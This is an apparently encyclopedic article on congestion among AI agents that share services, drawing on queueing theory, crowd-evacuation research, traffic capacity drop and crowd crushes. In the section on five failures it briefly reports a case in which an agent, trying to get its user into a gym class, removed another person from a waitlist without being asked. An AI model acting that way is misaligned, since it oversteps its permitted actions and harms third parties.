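# Congestion among AI agents: when more agents on shared infrastructure make everyone slower

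## Shared capacity and the ways it fails

Congestion among AI agents is the slowdown, and sometimes the failure, that results when many agents use the same limited resource at once. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a user without step-by-step instructions. Agents now search shops, book travel, edit shared code and trade, each for its own user, and they do much of this through the same websites and programming interfaces (the channels through which one program calls another). Crowd researchers have found that people pushing hard towards a narrow exit can get out more slowly than calm people, an effect they call faster-is-slower. Groups of agents may fail in the same way, or ordinary queueing may explain all the slowdowns and failures. If queueing explains them, the remedy is more capacity and the crowd research adds little.

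In February 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba gave away drinks through Qwen, its AI assistant, which could place and pay for orders inside the chat. Each voucher was worth 25 yuan at any of more than 300,000 shops, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Customers placed 10 million orders in the first nine hours, about 309 a second. The offer began on a Friday, and by Monday the assistant was turning purchase requests away because too many people were taking part, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. Some shops were also a bottleneck, because staff had to make the drinks. An even spread would have given each shop about 33 orders, but Michigan Public (2026) mentions chaos in some takeout shops. The case is good evidence of a shared bottleneck, but because these were people ordering through one company's assistant,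 it reveals little about how agents behave when they reach one.

Suppose a thousand agents use one booking service, and each sends a request every ten seconds on average, at random moments. The service can complete at most 100 requests a second, which is its capacity. The offered load is the number of requests that arrive per second, including repeated attempts, so here it also averages 100. Useful throughput is the work completed per second that still serves its purpose, which excludes duplicate bookings and confirmations that arrive after the agent has booked elsewhere. Delay is the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, including both waiting and processing.

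### What an ordinary queue predicts

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the delay for the simplest version of this service. Write μ for the service rate (how many requests per second the server completes when busy) and λ for the arrival rate. The mean time a request spends in the system is then

W = 1/(μ − λ).

The formula holds for a single server, with requests that arrive independently at random and service times that are also random, most of them short and a few long (an exponential distribution). Nobody gives up, nobody repeats a request, and λ stays below μ. With μ at 100 the results are these:

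| Active agents | Arrivals per second | Mean time per request | Average number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 50 milliseconds | 4 |
| 950 | 95 | 200 milliseconds | 19 |
| 990 | 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Processing alone takes 10 milliseconds on average, so even at 80 arrivals a second, most of the delay is waiting. Increasing the number of agents from 800 to 950 raises the load by less than a fifth but quadruples the delay. Adding another 40 agents multiplies the delay by five. With all 1,000 agents active, the formula gives no finite delay because the queue never settles to an average length.

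The last column comes from Little's law, under which the average number of requests in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) traces this to the fact that an item counted in a queue is also accumulating waiting time, so the law doesn't require a particular order of service or steady arrivals.

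The delay formula follows from Little's law. A new request finds an average of L others in the system. Each request, including the new one, needs an average of 1/μ seconds of service, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Substituting λW for L and solving for W gives W = 1/(μ − λ). The first equation holds because arrivals are random, so a new request finds an average queue rather than an unusually long one, and because service times are exponential, so a half-finished request needs as much further time, on average, as a new one.

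Agents can break these assumptions in two ways. A thousand agents told to try the moment tickets go on sale do not arrive at random, so demand in the first second is nothing like the average. Agents also react to delay by waiting, leaving, retrying or going elsewhere, and this reaction accounts for most of the difference between a crowd and a queue.

### Five failures under one description

"More agents make everyone slower" can describe at least five different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

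Saturation is the mildest failure. Demand reaches capacity, waiting grows, and useful throughput stays level. Suppose 1,200 agents use the booking service, and each waits for its answer, pauses ten seconds and sends the next request. The service completes 100 requests a second, so a full round takes twelve seconds, and each agent spends about two of them waiting for its answer. With 2,000 agents, the wait rises to about ten seconds, but the service still completes 100 requests a second. A single checkout in a busy shop behaves the same way, so explaining this takes no crowd theory. A report that agents "slowed each other down" is therefore not evidence of crowd-like behaviour unless someone also measured total throughput.

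In throughput decline, total useful throughput falls as more agents or more effort are added. Suppose a service answers requests in order of arrival, and agents stop waiting after three seconds without cancelling their requests. Once the backlog reaches 500 requests, a new one waits five seconds. The server is running at its full capacity of 100 requests a second, but useful throughput is zero because every answer reaches an agent that has stopped waiting. This form of decline ends when its cause ends. If arrivals drop back to 80 a second, the backlog shrinks by 20 a second, and within ten seconds new requests are again getting answers in time.

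Sometimes an overload continues after its trigger has gone. Computing researchers call this a metastable failure, within a framework that *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts it with traditional overload, in which throughput recovers once the shock is over. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with clients repeating any request that goes unanswered for four steps. The system recovers from a small surge. After a large enough one, the server spends so much time on repeats of requests it has already handled that the backlog keeps growing, even though new demand has returned to 30. The same paper argues that metastable failure and overload are not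 synonyms, because one of its cases, from a gaming platform, appeared as repeated swings in the number of active servers. "Self-sustaining overload" is the narrower and plainer term for the agent problem discussed here.

When agents crowd onto one resource, they can leave capacity on others idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers, one that could complete six jobs per round and one that could complete two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still left all moved back. These groups finished eight jobs in the first two rounds, when using both servers at full capacity would have finished all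 16.

In a deadlock, or gridlock, each agent holds something another needs, so none can proceed. For example, one agent holds the last seat on a flight while waiting for a hotel room, and another holds that room while waiting for the seat. To break the deadlock, one agent has to release its hold or the service has to let the holds expire. Faster servers won't help, and neither will waiting longer if the holds never expire.

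All five are measured in time or completed work. People in a dense crowd can suffer worse than delay, and it is useful to have a term for the equivalent among agents. Crush-like harm is damage beyond delay: lost safety messages, outages that spread, forced losses, and weaker users shut out. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) mentions an overload at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, that disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances for several hours. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes a much smaller case, in which an agent trying to get its user into a gym class removed another person from a waitlist without being asked. No server was overloaded, but places were scarce and the agent was more capable than the booking system was designed to handle, which is enough to push somebody else out.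 An average delay would not reveal this harm.

### The argument in four premises

To get from crowds to agents takes an argument, and resemblance doesn't supply one. Gershenson and Helbing (2015), in *When slower is faster*, collect cases from pedestrians, road traffic, logistics and fisheries in which a system performs worse as its parts try to do better. They list four necessary conditions: the system has an instability, something amplifies it, the system moves into a new stable state that is inefficient, and that state is one of overload. They leave open whether a single mathematical framework covers all their cases. Their conditions describe the system as a whole, and someone looking at a population of agents needs claims that can be checked against what the agents and the service do. Four such claims would carry the argument:

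1. Agents meet at a bottleneck.
2. Pressing harder wastes some of its capacity.
3. Agents press harder when service worsens, or choose alike when an option looks good.
4. Nothing holds them back in time.

If all four conditions hold, extra agents or extra effort reduce what the whole population gets done. Some failures need fewer conditions, and saturation needs only the bottleneck. Concentration can occur without wasted capacity at the bottleneck. In the simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, a rejected request used none of the server's capacity, and the loss came from the idle server beside it. Deadlock fits the argument badly because two patient agents can block each other without either one pressing.

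Agents would not meet at a bottleneck if their requests were spread over many resources with room to spare, or if capacity grew as fast as demand. Demand is growing. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites. Agents sent the sites it protects about eight times as many requests in October 2026 as in August. Of the October requests, 85% went to product and search pages and only 1.9% reached a checkout. These figures show growth but don't establish a bottleneck, because they combine traffic from many sites and don't measure how close any site came to its limit. The bottleneck may also be on the sending side. One product, Meta's Muse, accounted for 59% of the requests, and the servers that run it are also a shared resource, as Qwen's were.

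A crowd differs from a queue in that it wastes capacity, and this claim is the easiest to refute in a particular case. The test is whether useful throughput falls when the agents push harder and the service stays the same. If throughput stays level, the service is only saturated, and if it rises, the agents were right to push. Gershenson and Helbing cite work on aircraft evacuation in which competitive passengers were slower than calm ones through doors below a critical width and faster through wider doors. A service can get the effect of a wider door without a bigger server. In an example from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, serving first attempts before repeats can eliminate the overload, even though clients keep repeating as before. Whether pushing wastes capacity therefore depends at least as much on the service's design as on the agents' behavior.

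How agents respond to worsening service has to be tested, and it can differ from one model to the next. Evidence that agents wait longer after each failure would refute the claim that they press harder, and evidence that they spread themselves over the available options would refute the claim that they choose alike. Waiting longer after each failure is enough to remove the overload in the 35-request example. Early evidence suggests, however, that agents do choose alike. After Ezaki and colleagues showed agents a record of one successful request at a server that had just recovered, four of the five models they tested sent practically every valid request there, while the fifth favoured the smaller server. The market may reinforce this, since Meta and OpenAI products send 89% of agent requests in the data Rijo reports, and copies of one model that read the same page have some reason to pick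 the same item. Uniform choices become a problem only when they send one place more demand than it can finish before the deadline. When six agents all chose a server with room for six, nothing was lost.

Only a limit that acts before the waste begins, whether in the agent or at the entrance to the service, would refute the claim that nothing holds agents back in time. Alibaba's service did refuse requests, but it had already been disrupted when Reuters ran into those refusals on the Monday. Huang and colleagues found something similar in their survey of published incident reports on metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the incidents, and in over 55% of them engineers ended the failure by directly cutting the load, typically after hours of outage and in one case after three days. Those reports are a skewed sample, because companies write them when limits have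 failed, and an overload that a limit stopped in its first second leaves nothing to publish. The survey therefore describes failures well but gives almost no idea of how often existing limits prevent them.

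## The faster-is-slower effect at narrow exits

A crowd at a door differs from a queue only if pushing wastes some of the door's capacity. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (2000), in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, proposed a mechanism for this and simulated it. Their paper made the term "faster-is-slower" standard, and it had nearly 3,000 citations when Haghani and Ronchi (2023) reviewed it in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*. Most of the experiments with real people came later, and their results conflict on when the effect occurs and even on whether ordinary pushing can cause it.

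### How friction blocks a door

The social force model treats each person as a disc that obeys Newton's second law: mass times acceleration equals the total force. For one person of mass m and velocity v,

m dv/dt = m(v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls).

The first term on the right is the driving force. The person wants to move at a desired speed v₀ in a direction e, usually towards the door, and corrects any difference from the actual velocity over a time τ of half a second. Desired speed is the model's measure of urgency. For people leaving a room it is about 0.6 metres per second when they are relaxed, 1 in normal conditions and up to 1.5 when they are nervous. The other two terms add up the forces from other people and from walls. Between two people the force is

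f = [A exp((r − d)/B) + kg]n + κgΔv t.

Here d is the distance between their centres, r is the sum of their radii, and g is the overlap of the two discs, which is zero unless they touch. The direction n points away from the other person, t is perpendicular to n, and Δv is the speed at which the other person slides past. The exponential term is the social force, which represents the wish to keep a distance and acts before contact. The k term is the body force, which resists compression. The κ term is sliding friction, which resists one body's movement past another. Walls exert the same three forces.

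With the values that Helbing and colleagues chose, the more urgently people want to move, the fewer it takes to press bodies into contact. A person of 80 kilograms who is standing still and wants to walk at 1 metre per second pushes with 160 newtons. The social force that keeps people apart reaches 2,000 newtons at the moment of contact, so one person's push can't overcome it. But pushes add up along a line of people who have stopped, and thirteen people are enough. At a desired speed of 1.5 metres per second it takes nine people, and at 5 metres per second only three. Once bodies touch, an overlap of one centimetre and a sliding speed of half a metre per second produce 1,200 newtons of friction, five times the push of a person who is standing still and wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second.

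At a door, this friction produces blockages. People converge on the opening from all sides, and several reach it at once and form an arch from one doorpost to the other. The people behind keep pushing, which presses those in the arch against each other and increases the friction between them. Nobody can slip past a neighbour until the pushes happen to become uneven. Then the arch breaks, a group of people gets out, and another arch forms. Helbing and colleagues point out that far from any wall, friction doesn't slow the crowd on average, so a blockage also needs a bottleneck.

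In a simulation, 200 people left a room 15 metres square through a door 1 metre wide. The room emptied sooner as their desired speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second. Above that speed, the flow became irregular and the room took longer to empty.

The paper also describes how delay makes people want to move faster. It defines impatience as one minus the ratio of a person's average speed to the speed they first wanted. As impatience grows, their desired speed rises from its initial value towards a maximum. For example, someone who first wanted to move at 1 metre per second, has averaged 0.25 and could want at most 3 now wants 2.5. The extra urgency causes more clogging, which causes more delay. This resembles the premise that agents press harder when service worsens, but the model assumes this response, which isn't evidence that people behave this way.

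Sticco, Cornes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond the "faster is slower" effect*, explain why an arch holds for longer when people push harder. They reduce it to three people: two who stand still, less than a body's width apart, and one whom the crowd pushes through between them. Call the crowd's push F. It drives the middle person forwards, and a force of about the same size presses the two neighbours inwards. The middle person creeps forward at the speed where friction on both sides balances the push, roughly F/(2κg). The overlap g grows only with the logarithm of the push, as B ln(F/A), because the social force rises so steeply as bodies close up. The time needed to get free is therefore proportional to

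ln(F/A) / (F/A).

The delay increases until the pushing force F is about 2.7 times A, the force at first contact, and then decreases. Doubling F from 1.5A to 3A lengthens the delay by about a third, but doubling it from 5A to 10A shortens the delay by more than a quarter.

The full simulation behaved the same way. With 225 people and a door 1.2 metres wide, evacuation time rose as desired speed increased from 2 to 8 metres per second, then fell as it increased further to 20, the highest speed tried. With about 1,000 people, evacuation time began to fall at about 4 metres per second. People can't run at 20 metres per second, but a large crowd can produce the same pressure at a lower desired speed.

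Cornes, Frank and Dorso (2020) found the same reversal in *Microscopic dynamics of the evacuation phenomena* and noted that their simulated people cannot fall over. In the original simulation, once people tried to move faster than about 5 metres per second, the pressure began to injure some of them, and the injured became obstacles. The reversal is therefore mainly a result about the model, because a real crowd pushing this hard would suffer crush injuries before the reversal appeared.

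### Volunteers, sheep and glass beads

Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues (2015) looked for the effect in a physical experiment in *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks*. At the University of Navarra, 95 volunteers left a room as quickly as they could through a door 69 centimetres wide. In each run, they had to avoid all contact, were allowed soft contact, or were allowed to push softly. Feliciani, Zuriguel and colleagues (2020) later reanalysed the recordings in *Systematic experimental investigation of the obstacle effect* and report 10, 9 and 13 runs under these rules, respectively.

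The three rules produced different levels of urgency. Before the crowd packed together, its top speed towards the door was 0.41, 0.50 or 0.72 metres per second, and sensors on a doorpost recorded high pressure more often as the rules became looser. The average time between exits also grew each time the rules became looser, so the crowd took longer to leave when people pushed more.

This supports the predicted direction of the effect better than the predicted numbers. All three approach speeds are well below the 1.5 metres per second at which the simulated crowd began to slow down. At speeds this low, the model predicts that extra urgency helps. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because people who start in a dense group can't walk as fast as they would like.

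Pushing changed the average gap only slightly, but it had a strong effect on the longest gaps. Pastor and colleagues fitted the long gaps with a power law, in which the frequency of a gap of length t is proportional to t^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, so long gaps are less rare. The exponent was 6.8 without contact, 5.5 with soft contact and 4.2 with pushing. Doubling the length of a gap makes it about 111 times rarer when the exponent is 6.8, but only about 18 times rarer when it is 4.2. The margins of error overlap for no contact and soft contact, but not for no contact and pushing. The exponents in the human runs all stayed well above 2. At 2 or below, the average gap would not settle to a fixed value however long one watched, so an average flow rate would be meaningless.

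Evacuation time is the sum of the gaps between one person leaving and the next, so a few long gaps can outweigh an improvement in all the others. Suppose a crowd leaves with 90 gaps of 0.4 seconds and four blockages of 2 seconds each, a total of 44 seconds. If harder pushing shortens the ordinary gaps to 0.35 seconds but lengthens the blockages to 5 seconds, the total rises to 51.5 seconds.

Pastor and colleagues showed this trade-off directly by letting 500 glass beads run down a tilted, vibrating plate towards an opening three beads wide. They varied the driving force by changing the tilt. A steeper tilt shortened the gaps between beads during flow (those below 0.05 seconds), but it lengthened the clogs because the vibration needed more time to break an arch under a heavier load. In simulations, Cornes and colleagues found that blockages of one to three seconds accounted for most of the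 slowdown, while longer ones were not decisive.

The third test used a herd of about 75 sheep that entered a barn through a 94-centimetre door to feed. The researchers compared 20 cool days with 15 warm ones, because sheep are more active in the cold. On cool days the herd approached faster but took longer to get through, and the exponent fell from 4.5 to 3.3. Temperature changes how hard the sheep push only indirectly, but the result matches those of the other two tests.

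From these cases Pastor and colleagues propose four necessary conditions:

1. Separate bodies move under a driving force.
2. They have to pass through a constriction.
3. Friction between them stabilises the clogs.
4. Some source of energy breaks the clogs and restarts the flow.

The fourth condition separates the effect from deadlock, because a clog that nothing can break is permanent. The third condition, friction, is the least certain. In *Body and mind*, Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas (2022) obtained the effect at a 60-centimetre door in a simulation whose discs had no friction. They still needed the fourth condition, and met it by giving each simulated person a small random change of speed every second to prevent permanent jams. The result matters for comparisons with software, where requests have no physical friction. If friction is only one of the things that can hold a clog together,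 the comparison needs some process that holds clogs together, but that process need not resemble friction.

Urgency alone does not produce the faster-is-slower effect in ants. Soria, Josens and Parisi stressed ants with rising doses of repellent and obtained a curve that looked like faster-is-slower, but according to Pastor and colleagues, later work traced the slowdown to the repellent damaging the ants' ability to move. In *Efficient Egress of Escaping Ants Stressed with Temperature* (Boari, Josens and Parisi, 2013), the stressor was heat, and the more stressed ants got out faster. Ants do not compete for the opening or jam in front of it. Fish also leave without clogging, keeping their distance from one another, according to *Fish evacuate smoothly respecting a social bubble* (2023).

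Rodents do show the effect. *Main factor causing "faster-is-slower" phenomenon during evacuation* (Oh and Park, 2017) suggests that differences in speed within the group may be a key cause. Haghani and Ronchi reject animal experiments as a way of learning about human crowds. The ants are still informative for the general question, because they show that hurried individuals need not slow each other down if they don't pack together at the opening.

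### The dispute over human crowds

Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019), in *When 'push' does not come to 'shove'*, looked for the door width at which rushing stops slowing a crowd's exit, but found that the more urgent crowd got out sooner at every width they tested. In March 2017, they had 114 students leave a basketball court at the University of Melbourne through doors from 60 to 120 centimetres wide. The students moved at three levels of rush, the highest of which involved obvious pushing but no aggression. The crowd behind the exit reached nine people per square metre. People did come out in bursts that grew with the rush, much as the arch mechanism would suggest.

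Haghani and colleagues suggest that aggression may explain the difference from earlier experiments, with shoving slowing a crowd and milder pushing speeding it up. Cornes and colleagues repeat this explanation in the introduction to their simulation study and mention a proposal to rename the effect "aggressive egress-is-slower". But the explanation doesn't fit the Navarra experiment well. Volunteers there slowed down at a 69-centimetre door under rules that allowed only moderate pushing, while the Melbourne students sped up at a narrower door under similar rules. Haghani and colleagues also mention crowd size and the physical details of the door as possible causes. Crowd size is unlikely to explain the difference between these two experiments, which involved 95 and 114 people. Nobody seems to have settled the matter by testing both sets of instructions at the same door.

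Safety limits how far such experiments can go. Feliciani and colleagues describe runs in which 165 to 181 Spanish soldiers were free to push at a 75-centimetre door. Supervisors had to stop a couple of runs when someone got an arm trapped at the doorpost or was about to fall. The experiments also tested obstacles placed in front of the exit.

Door width is a better-established limit. Üsten, Sieben and colleagues (2026), in *A well-motivated model of pedestrian dynamics*, review the experiments and conclude that clogging reduces the flow only below a width of about 80 centimetres, and only when motivation is very high. One of the studies behind this is the aircraft evacuation work by Muir and colleagues, who paid a bonus to the first passengers out and found that competition helped only at wide openings. The simulations agree less well:

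| Source | People and door | Effect of more urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Haghani and colleagues | 114 people, 60 to 120 cm | Faster at every width |
| Pastor and colleagues | 95 people, 69 cm | Slower |
| Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas | 150 simulated people, 60 cm | Slower above 1.7 m/s, faster again beyond about 3 m/s |
| Echeverría-Huarte and Nicolas | 150 simulated people, 70 cm | Slightly slower at about 4 m/s |
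| Cornes and colleagues | 225 simulated people, 92 cm | Slower from about 1 to 5 m/s, then faster |
| Helbing and colleagues | 200 simulated people, 100 cm | Faster up to 1.5 m/s, then slower |
| Sticco and colleagues | 225 simulated people, 120 cm | Slower from about 2 to 8 m/s, then faster |

The last three rows come from the social force model and show the effect at doors where, in Üsten and colleagues' interpretation, real crowds do not. The shape of the simulated bodies may be part of the reason. Helbing and colleagues used discs 50 to 70 centimetres across, so their 1-metre door was less than two average bodies wide, and a disc cannot turn sideways to fit through.

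Haghani and Ronchi make the more basic objection that nobody knows how to measure desired speed except in free walking, so nobody can match a real crowd to a point on the simulated curve. Ordinary crowds may always be on the part of the curve where more urgency gets people out faster. Haghani and Ronchi also point out that 200 people in the model take at least about 120 seconds to get through a 1-metre door, and that real groups can be quicker.

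The model's assumptions about human behaviour have held up less well than its mechanics. Haghani and Ronchi checked the works that Helbing and colleagues cite as evidence of panic and found that some contradict it, including an article titled *The myth of panic*. Studies of emergencies do not support the claim that people in danger start competing with one another.

The impatience feedback is also doubtful as a general rule, because people who give up add nothing to the pressure at the door. Üsten and colleagues argue that motivation depends on how likely success looks, so someone who is repeatedly overtaken may stop trying. In their concert-entry experiments, pushing grew stronger near the gate, while some participants at the back disengaged, even though everyone had the same instructions.

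The same 2000 paper simulated concentration. Ninety people in a smoky room had to find two exits they could not see. When each relied heavily on the direction their neighbours were moving, the crowd jammed at one exit and underused the other. According to Haghani and Ronchi, real people take some account of what others do, but weigh it with other information rather than following blindly. Whether software agents give up, and whether they copy each other, depends on how their developers built them and has to be tested separately rather than assumed.

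### From doors to other systems

Gershenson and Helbing extend the idea to systems without physical contact. In one example, pedestrians want to cross a road without a marked crossing. Patient pedestrians wait for a large gap between cars, but a pushy one steps out and makes a car stop. Others follow, the cars behind form a long queue, and once they move again there is no usable gap until the whole queue has cleared. On average, everybody would have crossed sooner if all had been patient. In another example, the throughput of a machine that moves silicon wafers between chemical baths rose by about 30% after engineers left the wafers in the baths slightly longer, because the moves then interfered less with one another.

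These cases involve no friction or arches, so they are more promising models for software than doors are. They have little in common beyond the four general conditions that Gershenson and Helbing list, one of which is a change to a new, inefficient stable state. Even the original example, a crowd at an exit, fits that condition awkwardly. In experiments by Pastor and colleagues, clogs kept forming and breaking, so the crowd did not settle into a new state. A self-sustaining overload fits the condition much better.

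Gershenson and Helbing acknowledge that the effect may be overly simple, since it requires only a system with two phases that becomes less efficient when it crosses from one to the other. They respond that the effect occurs in many interesting systems at different scales, so understanding it better would be useful. They say the hard part is working out which interactions cause the loss of efficiency.

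The answer gives a reason to study the cases, but the objection still stands, because a description this loose would fit many systems even if their mechanisms had nothing in common. The work on doors is more specific, since it identifies what holds a clog together and what breaks it, and gives a width, about 80 centimetres, that further experiments can check. An operator who knew only that a booking service has a good state and a bad one could not work out how many agents or repeated requests would move it from one to the other.

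## Density thresholds in crowds, traffic and robot teams

A density threshold is the density above which flow falls or becomes unstable. Engineers who plan corridors and motorways use it to separate good conditions from bad, measuring density in people per square metre or vehicles per kilometre of lane. Researchers have estimated thresholds for walkers, cars and small robots, and the estimates for walkers alone differ by a factor of four.

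### Why flow peaks and then falls

The flow through a corridor is the number of people who cross a line each second, per metre of width. It equals density times speed, which is a form of Little's law. For example, a strip of corridor one metre wide and ten metres long holds 20 people at a density of two per square metre. If they walk at half a metre per second, each person spends 20 seconds in the strip, so one person leaves every second, which matches density times speed (2 × 0.5).

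The booking service in the first section completed 100 requests a second no matter how many were waiting. A crowd of walkers has no fixed rate, because people slow down as they lose the room for a full step. At low density, an extra person barely slows anyone, so the flow rises. The flow peaks at the density where adding 1% more people reduces speed by 1%. At higher densities, adding people reduces the flow.

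Engineers call the curve of flow against density the fundamental diagram. Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues (2008), in *Evacuation Dynamics*, describe the version by Weidmann, who collected 25 data sets, as apparently the most elaborate. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which uses his curve to tell simulated pedestrians how crowded their surroundings are, gives the speed as

v = v₀[1 − exp(−1.913(1/ρ − 1/5.4))].

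Here ρ is the number of people per square metre and v₀ is the walking speed on an empty path. At 5.4 people per square metre the speed reaches zero. If v₀ is 1.34 metres per second, the formula gives these values:

| People per square metre | Speed (metres per second) | Flow (people per second per metre of width) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
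| 5 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The shape of the curve is much better established than its exact values. In the guidelines and measurements that Schadschneider and colleagues compare, the highest flow ranges from 1.2 to 1.8 people per second per metre, the density at which it occurs from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre, and the density at which people stop moving from 3.8 to 10. Proposed explanations for this variation include differences between populations, between commuters and shoppers, and between one-way and two-way streams. Most of Weidmann's measurements above 1.8 people per square metre came from streams with people walking in several directions, so the falling part of his curve is based on a different kind of traffic from much of the rising part.

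The falling part of the diagram does not by itself show that crowding wastes capacity, because any queue behind a bottleneck produces points there. Cars waiting at a toll booth are dense and slow, and the flow through the queue is limited to what the booth lets out. In that case the low flow causes the high density, rather than the reverse. Showing that crowding wastes capacity requires evidence that the bottleneck itself lets fewer through once a queue has formed. Traffic engineers call this loss the capacity drop.

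### The capacity drop on roads

According to Gershenson and Helbing, free flow on a motorway breaks down at about 22 vehicles per kilometre per lane when traffic moves at 80 kilometres an hour, and at about 15 when it moves at 120, because faster cars need longer safety distances. Multiplying density by speed gives similar peak flows of 1,760 and 1,800 vehicles an hour, but the slower lane can hold nearly 50% more cars before free flow breaks down.

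Suppose a lane holds 20 vehicles per kilometre. At 80 kilometres an hour, the flow is stable and 1,600 vehicles pass every hour. If the drivers all try to do 120, the same density is above the threshold for stable flow. When somebody brakes, the next driver brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards until cars are stopping and starting. Gershenson and Helbing write that such stop-and-go waves can cut capacity by 30%, which would reduce 1,800 vehicles an hour to 1,260. A speed limit delays the breakdown partly by making speeds more alike, so fewer disturbances are large enough to grow.

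Most measured capacity drops are smaller than 30%. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, report losses of 3% to 18% across bottlenecks in different places and 5% to 18% at a single merge. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) puts the typical loss on expressways at about 10%.

Even a 10% drop in capacity can make a queue grow much faster. If a bottleneck passes 2,000 cars an hour in free flow but only 1,800 once a queue has formed, and 2,100 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour instead of the 100 it would without the drop. If 1,900 arrive each hour, traffic can flow freely for hours, but once a disturbance causes a queue, the queue keeps growing. The road then recovers only after arrivals fall below 1,800 an hour. This resembles a mild form of self-sustaining overload,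 because the queue can remain after its trigger has gone.

Han and colleagues used drone footage of two busy road sections in Nanjing to trace the loss to individual cars. A driver who has just braked sometimes accelerates late, which opens a gap in front of the car. The gap then travels through the bottleneck as empty road. In one example, two drivers lagged by 3.5 and 4.2 seconds. The highest flow at one of the sites was 2,080 vehicles an hour per lane, or one every 1.7 seconds, so each lag wasted room for at least two cars. The combined loss can be less than the sum of the individual losses, because a delay further ahead can slow the cars behind and partly close a gap that one of them has left. Han and colleagues use this overlap to explain why less traffic gets out of a moving jam than out of a queue at a fixed bottleneck.

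The wasted capacity on a road comes from slow restarting, rather than from pressing too hard as at a door. Sudden braking and aggressive lane changes often trigger the slow restarts, but a remedy aimed only at pushy drivers would miss part of the loss. On Japanese expressways, engineers have instead tried to get cars at the head of the queue to accelerate better.

Some economists doubt that the capacity drop exists. In *Two Empirical Tests of Hypercongestion*, Anderson and Davis studied three bottlenecks in California and found no loss of capacity at any of them during high demand, with enough data to rule out even small losses. Anupriya, Graham and colleagues (2021) compared this result with the earlier studies in *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways*. One engineering team had measured a drop of 5.1% to 8.5% at the Caldecott Tunnel approach near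 Oakland, where Anderson and Davis found none.

Each side has a fair criticism of the other's method. The engineering estimates rest on a few days of observation, while Anderson and Davis used several hundred. But Anderson and Davis counted a queue as starting when upstream speeds fell below 30 miles an hour, which Anupriya and colleagues consider an ambiguous marker. If queues start earlier, the "before" period includes some reduced flow, and the comparison will understate the drop. Anupriya and colleagues also find that ordinary curve fitting can badly bias the congested part of the diagram, because weather and driving style affect both density and flow. The Nanjing footage avoids the problem of dating queues because it shows the gaps directly, but it covers only five mornings. A drop of 5% to 10% seems likely at many bottlenecks, but probably not at every one.

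### How a crush differs from a jam

In a packed crowd, force passes from body to body, unlike in a traffic jam, where drivers keep a distance and stop, so a car at the back exerts no force on the car at the front. Fruin (1993), in *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, cites an Australian test in which five people, told to act as if in a panic, pushed on a guardrail with a force of 3,430 newtons. Crowds in several fatal accidents bent steel railings, which indicates forces of more than 4,500 newtons. He writes that virtually all crowd deaths come from pressure on the chest that prevents breathing, rather than from the trampling that the news media report.

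At about seven people per square metre, individuals lose control of their own movement. Fruin describes the crowd as almost a fluid, in which shock waves can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres. This can happen without anyone pushing hard, because people leaning on one another add to the force.

People pushing from the back of a crowd usually can't see the effect at the front. They have room to move, so they keep pressing forward, and when the front rows collapse, the sudden movement looks like progress. In 1943 someone fell on the stairs of an air-raid shelter in the London Underground while people at street level, alarmed by the sound of bombing, kept coming. The crush killed 173. Fruin also describes accidents at the ends of escalators and moving walkways, which keep delivering people whether or not the exit is clear. One at the 1970 world exposition in Japan injured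 42. He points out that crowd behaviour doesn't explain these accidents. The continued supply of people is enough to cause them, even if every passenger is calm.

Safety advice treats crowds as dangerous well below the density at which people stop moving. According to *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management* (Fruin, 1984), people start to touch involuntarily at about 3.6 per square metre, and dangerous forces may develop above about 5.4. *Crowd problems and crowd safety* reports that international guidance recognises a significant risk above four. Traffic law, however, allows eight standing passengers per square metre on a bus, which vfdb, the German fire protection association, calls scientifically unjustifiable in a technical bulletin. The physical limit is 11.8 people per square metre, based on the floor area that an average Central European body covers.

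Crowds have come close to that limit. On 12 January 2006, a crush killed more than 300 pilgrims at the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen extracted the pilgrims' positions and speeds from video of the area in front of the bridge. Local densities exceeded ten people per square metre. Above six per square metre, the local flow fell to a third or less of its earlier value, so fewer people left the area than entered it and the crowd became denser.

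The entrance was 44 metres wide, so arches like those that form at a narrow door can't explain the accident. The pilgrims moved smoothly at first. At 11:53 stop-and-go waves began to run backwards through the crowd, and at 12:19, at still higher density, the motion turned irregular and threw people in all directions. Some stumbled, others fell over them, and the fallen became obstacles. The crowd never stopped moving, even at the highest densities, where the flow-density curve would have predicted a standstill. This was part of the danger, because a crowd that is still moving can keep getting denser, whereas a jam of stationary cars gets longer.

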